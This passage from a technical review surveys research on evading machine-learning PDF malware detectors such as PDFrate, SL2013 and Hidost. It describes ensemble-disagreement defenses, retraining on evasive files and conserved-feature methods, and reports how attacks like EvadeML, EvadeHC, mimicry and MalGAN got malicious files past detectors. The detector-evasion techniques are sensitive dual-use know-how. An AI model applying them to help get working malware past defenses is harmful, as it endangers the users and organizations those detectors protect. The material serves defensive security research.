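| 90% | 5–95% | 3.01% | 0.012% | 0 |

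A narrow band is enough to stop most of these attacks, because the altered files scored close to an even split. Stopping the last 7 requires a wider band, which makes about 800 more benign files out of 100,000 uncertain. If a single dissenting vote were enough to make a file uncertain, 46% of the benign files would be uncertain.

The FPR in the table falls as the band widens only because uncertain files no longer count as false alarms. If the operator blocks uncertain files, the share of benign files blocked is the sum of the two columns for benign files, which is 0.51% at the usual threshold, compared with 0.15% by majority vote. For the attacker, blocking uncertain files has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a malicious verdict from 50% of the votes to 25%. If the operator delivers them and checks later, the attacker doesn't have to get below 25%, because the victim may open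 the file before the check.

### An ensemble of support vector machines

Smutz and Stavrou also asked whether disagreement could protect other kinds of classifier. A single SVM's score is no use as a warning, because the SVM can misclassify a file with high confidence. When they ran the gradient attack GD-KDE against one, it gave the altered files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious.

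They therefore trained 100 SVMs and counted their votes. In one set of trials, each SVM used all the training files but only a random subset of the features, a technique called feature bagging. The table shows how many files out of 100 the ensemble handled correctly. For the attack files, an uncertain verdict counts as correct.

| Share of features per SVM | Ordinary malicious files | Ordinary benign files | GD-KDE, features known | GD-KDE, training data also known |
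|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

In another set of ensembles, each SVM used all the features but only a random subset of the training files. These caught none of the attack files, whatever the size of the subset, and smaller subsets made them worse at detecting ordinary malware. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that the training set may not have been varied enough for the subsets to differ much. SVMs trained on similar files with the same features will have similar boundaries, so a file that evades one will tend to evade them all. With feature bagging, imitating a few influential features fools only the SVMs that use them. The Cagliari group evened out its feature weights for much the same reason.

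Raising the setting from 10% to 12.5% removes almost all of the protection but hardly changes the results on ordinary files. A developer who tuned the ensemble on ordinary files alone would choose 12.5%, because it does slightly better on benign files. At 10%, however, the ensemble flagged 7 of the 100 benign files as uncertain, far more than the random forests did.

Smutz and Stavrou also didn't test a gradient attack on the ensemble itself. They ran the ensemble on files from Mimicus's GD-KDE attack, which targeted a single SVM. They argue that a gradient attack on the ensemble is infeasible because there is no single predictable boundary to attack. A count of votes does change in jumps and so has no useful gradient. But each SVM bases its vote on a smooth score, and an attacker who knew the SVMs could follow the gradient of the average of those 100 scores.

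### Attacks that aim for a confident verdict

None of the replayed attacks was adaptive. Their designers published them before the defense existed, when a score just under 50% was enough to evade detection. Mimicus did choose the lowest-scoring of its candidate files, but evasion did not require it to keep searching for a score below 25%. The experiments therefore show that the defense catches attacks designed to beat a simple majority vote, but not how many files would get through if the attacker knew about the band.

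*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* tested EvadeHC, an attack that needs only the detector's verdict, on copies of PDFrate with lower thresholds for calling a file malicious. The attack started from the 500 Contagio files that EvadeML had used and could submit up to 2,500 variants of each. A sandbox confirmed that the successful variants still worked. With the threshold at 45% of the votes, EvadeHC evaded the detector for every file. Its success rate fell to 68% at a threshold of 40% and to 35% at a threshold of 35%. EvadeML, which also uses the detector's scores, had a success rate of 26% at the lowest threshold.

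If the operator blocks uncertain files, a threshold of 35% corresponds to the band from 35% to 65% in the trade-off table, where 12 of 100 mimicry files passed. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the forests and starting files differ, but they suggest that an attack that searches for a confident verdict does considerably better than one that doesn't. The experiment did not test a threshold as low as 25%, where the success rate would presumably have been even lower for the same number of attempts.

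The band makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. With the usual threshold of 50%, EvadeHC needed no more than 494 submissions to PDFrate for most files and 786 for the hardest. With the threshold at 35%, 2,500 weren't enough for two thirds of the files, though allowing more submissions could only have raised the success rate. A defender might notice thousands of similar files arriving from one source. The EvadeHC paper suggests storing past submissions to look for such series, and randomly reversing some verdicts near the threshold, but it tests neither idea. Both would fail against an attacker who can build a good copy of the detector and search for evasive files in private. Šrndić and Laskov had shown this was possible for the Contagio forest, because its training files are public.

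Low-confidence and high-confidence attacks can also be compared directly, though not on PDFs. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of spotting altered examples on eight datasets, such as spam web pages and images of digits. One method ranks examples by 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of one class. If p is the share of votes, this equals 1 − A. The paper scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random altered example as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

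For random forests, disagreement scored 0.99 against attacks that stop just across the boundary, but only 0.76 against attacks designed to produce a confident wrong verdict. One would expect this weakness from the PDFrate results.

Devos and colleagues proposed looking at how the trees reach their votes. A decision tree puts each example through a series of tests that ends at a leaf. An altered example may get enough votes for the wrong class by reaching a combination of leaves that no training example reached. The method takes the training examples that the forest correctly assigned to the same class, finds the one with the most similar leaves, and counts the trees in which the two examples reach different leaves. A high count is suspicious even if the vote is unanimous. The method scored 0.98 against low-confidence attacks and 0.95 against high-confidence ones, and usually took well under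 a millisecond per example. The attacks made small changes to feature values and didn't try to produce combinations of leaves seen in training. Pasting a whole benign document into a malicious PDF is a much larger change, and these tests don't show whether the method would detect it.

### Later methods tested on PDFs

Researchers have also looked for disagreement between whole detectors. In *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method for Malicious PDFs*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2021) observed that most evasive files are designed to fool one particular model. Their method therefore collects votes on the unaltered file from many altered models, whereas some later defenses collect votes on altered copies of one file.

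As Chao Liu explained in a talk on the paper, the developer first trains an ordinary detector, then varies the training parameters of six common types of model, including SVMs and random forests, to produce a group of 700 models. If the original detector labels a file benign, the system runs the file through the group and calculates the prediction inversion rate, the share of models that label it malicious. It flags the file if this rate exceeds the average for benign files by a chosen factor. In the test, the average rate was much lower for benign files than for any kind of evasive file. Liu said detection was slightly slower than with other detectors.

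This covers a case that mutual agreement analysis can miss, in which the forest is confidently wrong but other kinds of model are not. However, the system also filters out malformed files and mimicry attacks before classification, so its overall results can't be attributed to the 700 models alone. Variety among the models may not help by itself, since in Smutz and Stavrou's SVM experiments it helped only when the models used different features. The method also relies on the attacker targeting a single model. An attacker who knew about the ensemble could build his own and search for files that fool most of its models.

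*Leveraging Adversarial Samples for Enhanced Classification of Malicious and Evasive PDF Files* (2023), from the American University of Beirut, criticizes treating uncertainty as a sign of evasion. It argues that the choice of band is arbitrary, that a strong attack can produce a confident wrong verdict, and that many uncertain files aren't evasive. The evidence from PDFrate supports the last two points. Of the 200 uncertain files in the best operational result, 182 were benign, and nobody is known to have tampered with the other 18. This matters more if the operator wants to know who is under attack than if the aim is only to find unreliable verdicts, as it was for Smutz and Stavrou.

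The Beirut paper instead trains a separate classifier to recognize evasive files, using examples from earlier attack studies. Two versions identified evasion with 88% and 94% accuracy on 500,000 artificial samples. A neural network generated these samples as rows of feature values designed to look like evasive files, so the test didn't involve working PDFs. Such a classifier also needs examples of an attack to learn to recognize it, whereas a split vote can expose a new attack.

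## Retraining on evasive files, from 2016

Iterative retraining tries to correct the detector's mistakes, whereas setting aside the files on which an ensemble disagrees leaves them uncorrected. The developer attacks his own detector, adds the evasive files to the training data with the label "malicious", and trains again. He knows these labels are right because every evasive file started out as known malware. Xu and colleagues had worried about a riskier practice, in which the operator retrains on files that outsiders submit and guesses the labels. An attacker could then poison the training data by submitting misleading files.

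### The loop and the game behind it

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, described the method in a form that works with any classifier and any simulated attack:

1. Train a detector on the labeled files.
2. Attack it, starting from each malicious file in the training data.
3. Add the evasive versions that are not already there, labeled malicious.
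4. Repeat until the attack produces nothing new.

Suppose the attack adds metadata and a few pages to the four-object file from the first section, and the first detector then labels it benign. After retraining on the modified file, the detector relies less on metadata and pages. The next attack has to use another weakness, such as the script's optional Length entry. Ideally, the loop ends when every change that would still fool the detector would also break the exploit.

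The loop is an approximate way of playing a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and responds. The defender moves first because he has to deploy a detector before anyone can attack it. He should therefore choose the detector that will do best after the attacker has responded, which is the one with the lowest adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = errors on benign files + errors on malicious files after the attacker's best response

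(Li and colleagues also include a penalty on the size of the weights.) Minimizing this directly is hard, because every adjustment to the detector can change the attacker's response. SL2013 has 6,087 features, and according to Li and colleagues, an earlier general method could handle only 10 to 30.

Li and colleagues proved that the loop minimizes an upper bound on the lowest achievable adversarial risk. When the loop ends, the training data already contain the attacker's best response to the final detector for every malicious training file, since otherwise the attack would have produced a new file. If the detector makes 5 errors on this enlarged training set, the benign files it mislabels and the malicious files it misses after the attacker's best response total at most 5. The total may be lower because some of the errors may be on evasive versions from earlier rounds.

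The proof covers only the training files and assumes that the simulated attack always finds the best response. The developer also can't remove the added files or give them less weight, even though they tilt the training data toward malware. Li and colleagues extended the result to a local search that starts from many random points, with a correction for the chance that it misses the best response. Their experiments used spam and handwritten digits. The loop usually needed 5 to 20 rounds, and on a spam filter with 30 features it did nearly as well as the earlier method that minimizes the risk directly.

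EvadeML is a random search with a time limit and can return a different file on each run, so it gives no such assurance. Only experiments can show how well retraining with it works.

### The report of an 85% false positive rate

The first experiments with retraining on evasive PDFs were discouraging. The EvadeML researchers retrained the 2016 version of Hidost, a random forest, on evasive files that their attack had produced. Chen and colleagues later cited this work as showing a false positive rate "as high as 85%". They took this and a similar result for Android malware (67%) as a warning about retraining in general.

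The figure comes from a talk, Evans (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by one of the EvadeML developers. Evans gave the FPR on two sets of benign files:

| Benign files | Original Hidost | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Genome" | 0% | 78% | 85% |
| Contagio | 0% | 30% | 53% |

The slides don't define "Genome". Xu and colleagues' 2016 paper used "external genome" for the benign PDFs from which EvadeML takes material to insert into malware, so the 85% was probably measured on these donor files or on the pool they came from. The set must have been larger than the three donors used in the 2016 attack, which were chosen from 179 benign files, because three files can't produce a rate of 85%.

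If EvadeML keeps pasting pages from the same few reports into malware, that would explain why the rate is so high. The evasive files would contain structural paths from those reports and would all be labeled "malicious". If few benign training files have the same paths, a classifier can fit the data by treating the paths as signs of malware, and it will then flag the reports too. The FPR on Contagio's ordinary benign files was lower, but it was still 53%, which would make the detector useless.

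In two earlier talks, given three months apart and both titled *Classifiers Under Attack*, Evans (2016, 2017) reported what happened when the developers added benign files along with the evasive ones. The results slide in the 2016 talk is headed "(Probably) Doesn't Work".

| Training data added to Hidost | FPR | Files on which EvadeML succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Evasive files (2016) | 77% | 49% |
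| Evasive files and new benign files (2016) | 0% | 100% |
| Evasive files and all benign files available to the attacker (2017) | 7% | 11% |

In the 2016 experiment, the new benign files eliminated the false alarms but also the added robustness. The 2017 experiment kept most of the robustness and had far fewer false alarms than the detectors retrained on evasive files alone. Evans doesn't explain the difference in his slides, though the later run may have included more rounds of retraining. The 2017 result shows that retraining doesn't have to raise the FPR to 85%, but an FPR of 7% is still far too high for deployment, because it would mean about 7,000 false alarms on the 99,703 benign documents from the university network in the first section.

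### Ten rounds against EvadeML

Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues ran a much fuller experiment. They reported the results for SL2013 in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* (2017) and added Hidost and two versions of PDFrate in a 2019 paper.

They trained SL2013 on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign files from Contagio. Of the 500 malicious files that Xu and colleagues had attacked, 400 were in the training data and 100 in the test data. Running EvadeML on all 400 would have taken too long, so they picked 40 at random. In each round they attacked the current detector with EvadeML, starting from these 40 files, and added the results to the training data. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer produce an evasive version of any of the 40. They then ran EvadeML on the 100 test files.

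For comparison, they also retrained the detectors on a cheap feature-space attack. The table shows evasion robustness against EvadeML on the 100 test files.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on feature-space attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 60% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFrate, real-valued features | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFrate, binarized features | 100% | not needed | 100% |

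Retraining on EvadeML files barely reduced performance on ordinary files. For SL2013, the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR (AUC) stayed above 99.9%. The gain in robustness is far too large to be due to chance, although with 100 test files the differences between 96%, 98% and 100% mean little.

The retrained SL2013 stopped most of EvadeML's attempts with the same 6,087 features as before. Those features evidently contained enough information to do this, but the original training had put too little weight on it. Xu and colleagues had instead suspected that all the features of SL2013 and PDFrate were too easy to manipulate, and that a robust detector would need deeper ones.

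The detector is likely to be less robust outside this experiment, for three reasons. First, the test attack was very similar to the training attack. Tong and colleagues used the same benign donor files for both, so the detector may have learned in part to recognize pieces of those files. An attacker can take material from any PDF on the web, and a test with new donors would have shown how much the choice of donors matters.

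The test files also resembled the training files. According to Xu and colleagues, 333 of the 500 files exploit one group of flaws in Adobe's PDF reader, and the other 167 exploit one other flaw. A random split would put both kinds in both sets. The results therefore show that 40 examples were enough to protect against other files with the same exploits, but not that the protection extends to new exploits.

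EvadeML was limited to 20 generations of 48 variants per file. In the original study, it needed four rounds to evade PDFrate on all 500 files, with each round reusing sequences of edits that had worked or looked promising before. An attacker with a larger budget might evade detection on some of the files that count as robust here.

### Retraining on altered feature values

The feature-space attack looks for a feature vector x that minimizes

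Q(x) = f(x) + λ × (number of features changed)

where f is the detector's malice score and λ is the cost of each change. The search picks a feature at random, flips it if that lowers Q, and continues until no single flip helps. It then repeats the process from other starting points and keeps the best result. With λ = 0.05, changing 20 features is worthwhile only if the score falls by more than 1. With λ = 0.005, a fall of more than 0.1 is enough, so the simulated attacker makes many more changes.

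For SL2013, the lower cost gave better robustness. Even then, the median score of the files EvadeML produced was only slightly above the threshold for a malicious verdict, so a somewhat stronger attack might have evaded the detector on many more. The lower cost also made the loop converge so slowly that training took nearly as long as with EvadeML.

Tong and colleagues also tried to make the simulated attacker more realistic. They penalized changes to features that are more common in malicious files ten times as heavily, on the assumption that the exploit is more likely to need them. Evasion robustness fell to 10%, worse than with no retraining, so a feature's frequency in malware is evidently a poor guide to whether an exploit needs it.

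The main problem is that the attack can make changes that a real attacker can't. In the four-object file, it can flip /OpenAction/JS and /OpenAction/S from 1 to 0. This lowers the score a lot, but removes the script and leaves a description of a harmless document. Because such changes are effective, the search tends to select them over the additions and deletions that would leave the exploit working. The detector is then retrained on few examples of the files that EvadeML produces.

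This probably also explains why feature-space retraining performed worse at low FPRs. The training data include descriptions of nearly harmless documents labeled "malicious". To fit them, the classifier has to raise scores across that whole region, which also contains real benign files. Some of these benign files then score higher than some real malware. The operator can raise the threshold to avoid flagging them, but then the detector misses more malicious files. When Tong and colleagues later prevented the simulated attacker from changing the features an exploit needs, most of this loss disappeared.

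SL2013 kept an AUC above 99% after feature-space retraining, but its detection rate dropped at the low FPRs that matter in practice. The AUC barely reflects this loss because it averages the detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. A detector that caught no malware at any FPR below 0.5% and all of it above that would have an AUC of 99.5%, yet it would be worthless to an operator who could tolerate an FPR of only 0.1%.

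Retraining with the feature-space attack worked much better on PDFrate. With real-valued features, it beat retraining on EvadeML files, but by only 4 files out of 100. Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of features affects whether a simplified attack is good enough for training. They could find this out only by testing against the realizable attack, so a developer who skips EvadeML in training still needs it, or something like it, for evaluation.

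### Why the false alarms differ so much

Evans retrained a detector based on structural paths with files from EvadeML, as did Tong and colleagues. Evans reported a false positive rate of 53% on Contagio's benign files, while Tong and colleagues found almost no loss on files from the same archive.

Part of the difference could come from the metrics. Evans reported the FPR at a fixed threshold, while Tong and colleagues reported the AUC, which measures only how well the scores separate the two classes. If retraining raised every score by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change, but many benign files could cross the threshold. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues retrained with thousands of benign Contagio files, and a classifier that flagged half of them would fit its training data very badly.

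The benign training files are a more likely cause. Tong and colleagues drew their 4,476 benign training files and 4,459 benign test files from the same archive, so the detector was trained on many files like the benign ones in the test. Evans's detector may not have been. In his 2016 results, accuracy on the detector's test set stayed at 99.83% after retraining, even as the FPR on a separate group of benign files rose to 77%. The increase in false positives was thus concentrated in particular benign files, and adding more of them to the training data eliminated it.

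The number of evasive files probably matters too. Tong and colleagues added at most 40 files per round, or 400 in all, to a training set of about 10,000. Evans doesn't give the number for Hidost, but the original EvadeML study produced 2,859 evasive files against SL2013 and 16,985 against PDFrate. Thousands of files containing material from the same few donors would make a classifier much more likely to treat that material as malicious. The type of classifier may also matter, since Evans retrained a random forest and SL2013 is a support vector machine.

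If this explanation is right, the 85% figure is a poor estimate of the false alarms that retraining causes on familiar files. When Chen and colleagues retrained a neural network on insertions and deletions of whole subtrees, 99.88% of its alarms on test files were correct. The 85% figure still points to a danger, because an organization's own documents may come from software that is rare in the training data. Tong and colleagues didn't test their detectors on benign files from another source. Measuring the FPR on such files, and on EvadeML's donor files, would show whether their detectors have the same weakness.

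### The cost of sandbox runs

Retraining on working files is slow because EvadeML runs every variant in a sandbox. Xu and colleagues could test about 1,000 files an hour with 16 virtual machines on one desktop computer. Finding an evasive variant took an average of 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against SL2013, and the sandbox accounted for more than 90% of that time.

Retraining takes longer as the detector improves, because EvadeML has to try more variants. If it never succeeds on a file, it tries the maximum of 20 × 48 = 960. The last round of retraining, in which it fails on all 40 files, therefore takes about 38,400 sandbox runs, or 38 hours on the desktop computer. Tong and colleagues used two large servers and still needed about six days for SL2013.

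At that pace, running the loop on all 400 available files would take about two months. The general method requires attacking every malicious training file, which would take more than two years for 5,586 files. It would also be impossible for most of them, because a developer can produce evasive training files only from malware that he can get to run. Of 9,688 Contagio files whose code appeared to contact the network, only 1,414 did so in Xu and colleagues' sandbox. Some of the rest need a different PDF reader, for example, and others may detect the sandbox and stay inactive.

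This extra work occurs during training, however. Once in use, the detector can classify a file about as quickly as before, whereas Smutz and Stavrou's method marks some files as uncertain every day, and those need a second look. But a developer who updates the detector to keep up with new malware may have to repeat at least part of the loop each time.

### Training on mass-produced examples

A developer can produce far more examples by generating feature values without building any files. *Leveraging Adversarial Samples for Enhanced Classification of Malicious and Evasive PDF Files* did this for its 500,000 test samples. Running that many real files through the desktop sandbox would have taken about three weeks.

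The paper compares three systems that relied heavily on evasive training examples with a baseline that had none. On the generated samples, their F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 80% higher than the baseline's. This figure does not cover the study's test set of about 100,000 real PDFs.

How much this improvement means depends on whether the test attacks differed from the training attacks. A generator that learns from known evasive files produces more files of the same kind, so if the training and test files came from the same attacks, a large gain over a baseline that had never seen them would be expected. The gain would be much stronger evidence if the test samples came from an attack left out of training, but the comparison with the baseline doesn't establish that they did. This matters because MalGAN, which Tong and colleagues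 had not used for retraining, evaded most of their EvadeML-trained detectors on every file.

The test also left out the attacker's response. It used the same samples for every system, which was enough to show that the baseline had a weakness the new systems largely lacked. In the Stackelberg game, though, the attacker can study the retrained detector and search for files that evade it. Tong and colleagues included that step by running EvadeML again on the finished detector. They used only 100 test files but ran a new search for each one.

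## Protecting the features an exploit needs, 2019

Retraining on altered feature values worked poorly for SL2013 and Hidost, largely because the simulated attacker was free to delete the exploit. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for the few features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function, which they call *conserved features*, and stopped the simulated attacker from changing them. Other kinds of detector could use the same idea. For example, a spam message meant to spread a link must contain a link, however the spammer rewords the rest.

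A conserved feature is not necessarily evidence that a file is malicious. Removing a PDF's /Pages entry can stop a script from running, but nearly every PDF has one, so its presence is almost no evidence either way.

### Testing each object in a sandbox

Tong and colleagues use a program to find the conserved features of a malicious file. The program deletes an object, repacks the rest as a new PDF and runs it in a sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behavior, the object's structural path is not conserved. Otherwise, the path becomes a candidate conserved feature. When several objects share a path, the program deletes them together so that the feature changes from 1 to 0.

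The program then tests each candidate path a second time. It replaces the object at that path with one from a benign PDF, instead of deleting it, and runs the file again. The path stays on the list only if the replacement also stops the malicious behavior.

The table shows how this might work for the four-object file from the first section, assuming that the script is compressed and that the PDF reader won't open a document without pages.

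| Path | Object deleted | Object replaced | Conserved in this file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /Type | exploit runs | | no |
| /OpenAction | exploit fails | exploit fails | yes |
| /OpenAction/S | exploit fails | exploit fails | yes |
| /OpenAction/JS | exploit fails | exploit fails | yes |
| /OpenAction/JS/Length | exploit runs | | no |
| /OpenAction/JS/Filter | exploit fails | exploit runs | no |
| /Pages | exploit fails | exploit fails | yes |

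A PDF reader needs the Filter entry to decompress the script, but a benign file that uses the same compression has an identical entry, so swapping the two does not break the script. The replacement for /Pages fails here because it refers to pages that were not copied from the benign file.

The second test removes some features that meet the definition, because replacing an object leaves its path in place and the feature stays at 1. The procedure drops the Filter feature from the list, for example, even though setting that feature alone to 0 would break this exploit. The simulated attacker can therefore still delete some features that an exploit needs.

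The program also records which paths depend on which. Deleting /OpenAction, for instance, removes every path below it as well.

Each malicious file gets its own list, and the lists conflict, because a path that one exploit needs may be useless to another. Tong and colleagues wanted a single list for the whole detector, so they merged the lists with a procedure called forward elimination. It starts with every path that is conserved in at least one file, and removes a path if

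files in which it is not conserved ≥ β × files in which it is conserved

with β set to 3. Any paths that depend on the removed path go too, since an attacker who can delete an object can delete everything below it.

With β = 3, a path stays on the merged list if it is conserved in more than a quarter of the files that contain it. Suppose ten of the analyzed files contain /OpenAction/JS, and it is conserved in seven of them. The other three may hold a second copy of the script elsewhere. The path stays because 3 is less than 3 × 7. If /OpenAction/JS/Filter is conserved in two files and not in eight, it is dropped because 8 is more than 3 × 2. For some files, the merged list will therefore protect features that the attacker could safely remove, and for others it will leave out features that the exploit needs.

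The procedure left eight conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, seven out of 961 for Hidost, and four out of 135 for the binarized version of PDFrate. Tong and colleagues give /OpenAction/JS as an example of a path to the malicious code, and /Names and /Pages as examples of paths that support it.

This takes far less sandbox time than retraining with EvadeML. The four-object file has about a dozen paths, so it would need about a dozen runs for the deletions and a few more for the replacements. EvadeML can use 960 runs on one file in a single round of retraining. A file with hundreds of objects would take longer, but the developer only has to analyze it once.

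The quality of the lists depends on the sandbox and the malware sample. If an altered file fails to run for an unrelated reason, such as a delay in the sandbox, the program will wrongly mark the deleted object as necessary to the exploit. The sandbox also gives reliable results for only a narrow selection of malware, and an exploit that needs no script would have a different list of conserved features.

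Deleting one object at a time can also miss features the exploit needs. If a file has two entries that each launch the script, deleting either one leaves the other working, so neither counts as conserved. But deleting both would make the file harmless.

### Why eight features do not make a good detector

If an attacker can't change the conserved features, a detector could use those alone. Tong and colleagues tried this with the eight in SL2013. For comparison, they trained a linear SVM with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and adjusted the penalty until eight features were left.

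| Features used | Evasion robustness against EvadeML | AUC on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,087 | 16% | about 99.9% |
| The 8 chosen by the L1 penalty | 20% | above 99% |
| The 8 conserved features | 100% | just under 95% |

The detector that used only conserved features stopped EvadeML completely. This isn't very surprising, since Tong and colleagues had selected those features by deleting and replacing objects, which is much of what EvadeML does, and had checked the results in the same sandbox.

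An AUC of nearly 95% means that a randomly chosen benign file scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one about 5% of the time. The detector did particularly badly at low false positive rates.

The eight-feature detector can hardly tell files apart. Eight yes-or-no features allow at most 256 combinations, and fewer in practice, because a file can't have /OpenAction/JS without /OpenAction. Files with the same combination get the same score. A harmless form that runs a script on opening can match the four-object file on all eight features, so the detector has to flag both or neither. The fonts, metadata and page contents that would help to distinguish them are among the 6,079 features it doesn't use.

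About 1% of the benign files in Šrndić and Laskov's data contained JavaScript. A detector that flagged that share of the 99,703 benign documents from the university network in the first section would raise about 1,000 false alarms, in traffic that contained 297 malicious files.

The L1 penalty selects features that separate ordinary malware from ordinary benign files, whether or not an attacker can change them. Only three of the eight features it selected for SL2013 were conserved, as were three of seven for Hidost and one of four for PDFrate. Tong and colleagues then relaxed the penalty until it selected every conserved feature. That took 510 features for SL2013, 154 for Hidost and 83 for PDFrate, which is more than half of PDFrate's total. A developer therefore can't identify the conserved features by how well they predict malware, and has to run altered files to see which still work.

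### Retraining with the conserved features held fixed

Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features in the detector and used the conserved ones only to restrict the simulated attacker. In each round of retraining, the attack looks for the feature vector x that solves

minimize f(x) + λ c(x_M, x)

subject to xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

The first line is the feature-space attack from the previous section, where x_M is the original malicious file and c is the cost of the changes. The second line is new, and it is easy to apply because the search only has to skip the conserved features when selecting the next change.

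Suppose that deleting /OpenAction/JS from the four-object file would lower its score by 1.2, while adding /Metadata would lower it by 0.3. Without the second line, the search would soon delete the script. That line forces it to add metadata and fonts or drop the optional Length entry instead. The resulting examples look more like the files a real attacker would produce, and the detector learns that such changes don't make a file with a script safe.

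The restricted attack can still produce impossible files. For example, it could add the path to a page's font without adding the page's list of resources, because the second line does not account for how the other features depend on one another. The restriction also stops the simulated attacker from adding a conserved feature that the original file lacked, although a real attacker could often do this without harming the exploit.

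With λ = 0.005, retraining SL2013 took 220 rounds and produced 4,461 altered examples, whereas retraining on EvadeML files had taken ten rounds and added at most 400. Producing so many examples was practical because the search changes feature values and never runs a file.

Retraining with the restriction raised robustness against EvadeML to 87% for SL2013 and 100% for Hidost, compared with 62% and 70% without it. The restriction also recovered most of the accuracy lost on ordinary files. Both detectors had an AUC of about 99.9%, and Hidost had a higher detection rate at false positive rates below 1%. Binarized PDFrate, which EvadeML already couldn't evade, improved only in accuracy, with its AUC rising above 99.99%.

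Even a perfect score on 100 test files is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. But the improvements of 25 files for SL2013 and 30 for Hidost are too large to be explained by the choice of test files.

SL2013 was still less robust than after retraining on EvadeML files, when it reached 96%, possibly because the single merged list leaves some exploits unprotected and some altered examples therefore still describe harmless files. In an early version of the experiment, Tong and colleagues tried to compensate by adding 4,496 mimicry examples after the last round. For each benign training file, they picked a malicious file at random and copied its features into the benign file's vector. The resulting vector kept everything the exploit needed and looked more benign than the original malware. Retraining once more on these examples raised SL2013's robustness from 87% to 94%.

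Tong and colleagues also tried a simpler list that contained only features related to JavaScript, which an expert could write down without the sandbox procedure. With this list, SL2013's robustness rose to 100%, better than with the full list, while Hidost's fell to 53%, worse than with no protected features. This suggests that protecting the exploit is not the whole explanation, since a partial list should then have given results between those of no list and the full one. Tong and colleagues say it remains an open question how much small changes to the list matter. A developer who adopts the method would therefore have to test their own list against an attack on real files.

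### Five attacks left out of the training

So far, all the tests of these detectors used EvadeML. To find out whether the retrained detectors were also robust to other attacks, Tong and colleagues tested them against five.

Three of the attacks are mimicry, reverse mimicry with a hidden script, and MalGAN, all described in the first section. For each malicious file, the mimicry attack tried 30 benign files as models and kept the most successful result, which the sandbox then checked. The fourth, Mimicry+, is an improved version of mimicry. The fifth is a custom attack that uses a flaw in PDFrate's feature extraction software to make it misread a file that still works.

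The table gives evasion robustness for each detector and type of retraining, with EvadeML included for comparison. The figures for Mimicry+, reverse mimicry and the custom attack come from the slides of a 2019 talk by Tong and colleagues. Real-valued PDFrate has no entries in the last column because conserved features are defined only for yes-or-no features.

| Attack | Detector | Retrained on EvadeML files | Retrained on feature-space attacks | Retrained with conserved features fixed |
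|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvadeML | SL2013 | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| EvadeML | Hidost | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| EvadeML | PDFrate, real-valued | 96% | 100% | |
| EvadeML | PDFrate, binarized | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, real-valued | 6% | 100% | |
| Mimicry+ | PDFrate, binarized | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse mimicry | Hidost | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, real-valued | 32% | 100% | |
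| Reverse mimicry | PDFrate, binarized | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Custom attack | PDFrate, real-valued | 30% | 100% | |
| MalGAN | Detectors with yes-or-no features | 0% in most cases | | mostly robust |

Retraining on EvadeML files gave much narrower protection than the first four rows suggest. Real-valued PDFrate stopped EvadeML on 96% of files but Mimicry+ on only 6%, and MalGAN evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time. This is probably because EvadeML explores few of the possible changes. It stops at the first variant that works and takes new material from the same small set of benign files, so a detector can learn to recognize the results without learning much about other ways to look benign. The feature-space search can try any feature in the detector's list, so its examples are more varied.

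EvadeML found no files that evaded binarized PDFrate, so there was nothing to retrain the detector on, and the figures in its EvadeML column are for the version without retraining. Mimicry+ got 16% of its files past that version, which shows that the detector's perfect score against EvadeML was partly due to EvadeML's limits.

In the table, feature-space retraining in general accounts for more of the robustness than conserved features do. Both versions of PDFrate scored between 98% and 100% against every listed attack after feature-space retraining alone, so holding the conserved features fixed could add almost nothing. It made a large difference for the structural detectors, raising Hidost's robustness against reverse mimicry from 47% to 97%. A file made by reverse mimicry has nearly all the paths of a real benign document, along with the few that the script needs. To catch it, the detector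 has to weight those few paths heavily enough to outweigh the rest, and training with the restricted attack teaches it to do that.

Tong and colleagues report that the custom attack defeats the conserved features of binarized PDFrate, meaning the extraction software records a false value for something the exploit needs. The simulated attacker was never allowed to make that change, yet the retrained detector still caught the altered files. They call this result surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

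Alternatively, retraining may have made some detectors more likely to label any unusual file malicious, which would raise robustness against every attack. Real-valued PDFrate fits this explanation. After feature-space retraining, it stopped every attack in the table, but its AUC fell slightly below 99%, and it missed noticeably more ordinary malware at FPRs below 1.5%. The detectors retrained with conserved features had much better AUCs. But the AUC doesn't give the FPR at the threshold used in the attacks, and one later comparison reported an FPR of 4.96% for this method.

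Some of the evidence comes from MalGAN, which outputs only feature vectors, not working files. For a structural detector, an attacker should be able to build files that match those vectors. PDFrate's features are harder to change separately because adding content also alters sizes and positions, but recording only whether each feature is zero removes most of that difficulty. MalGAN's success against the EvadeML-trained detectors is therefore credible evidence that working files could evade them. Its failure against the others is weaker evidence that they are robust, because an attacker who can also delete objects has more options than MalGAN.

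### Attackers who know which features are protected

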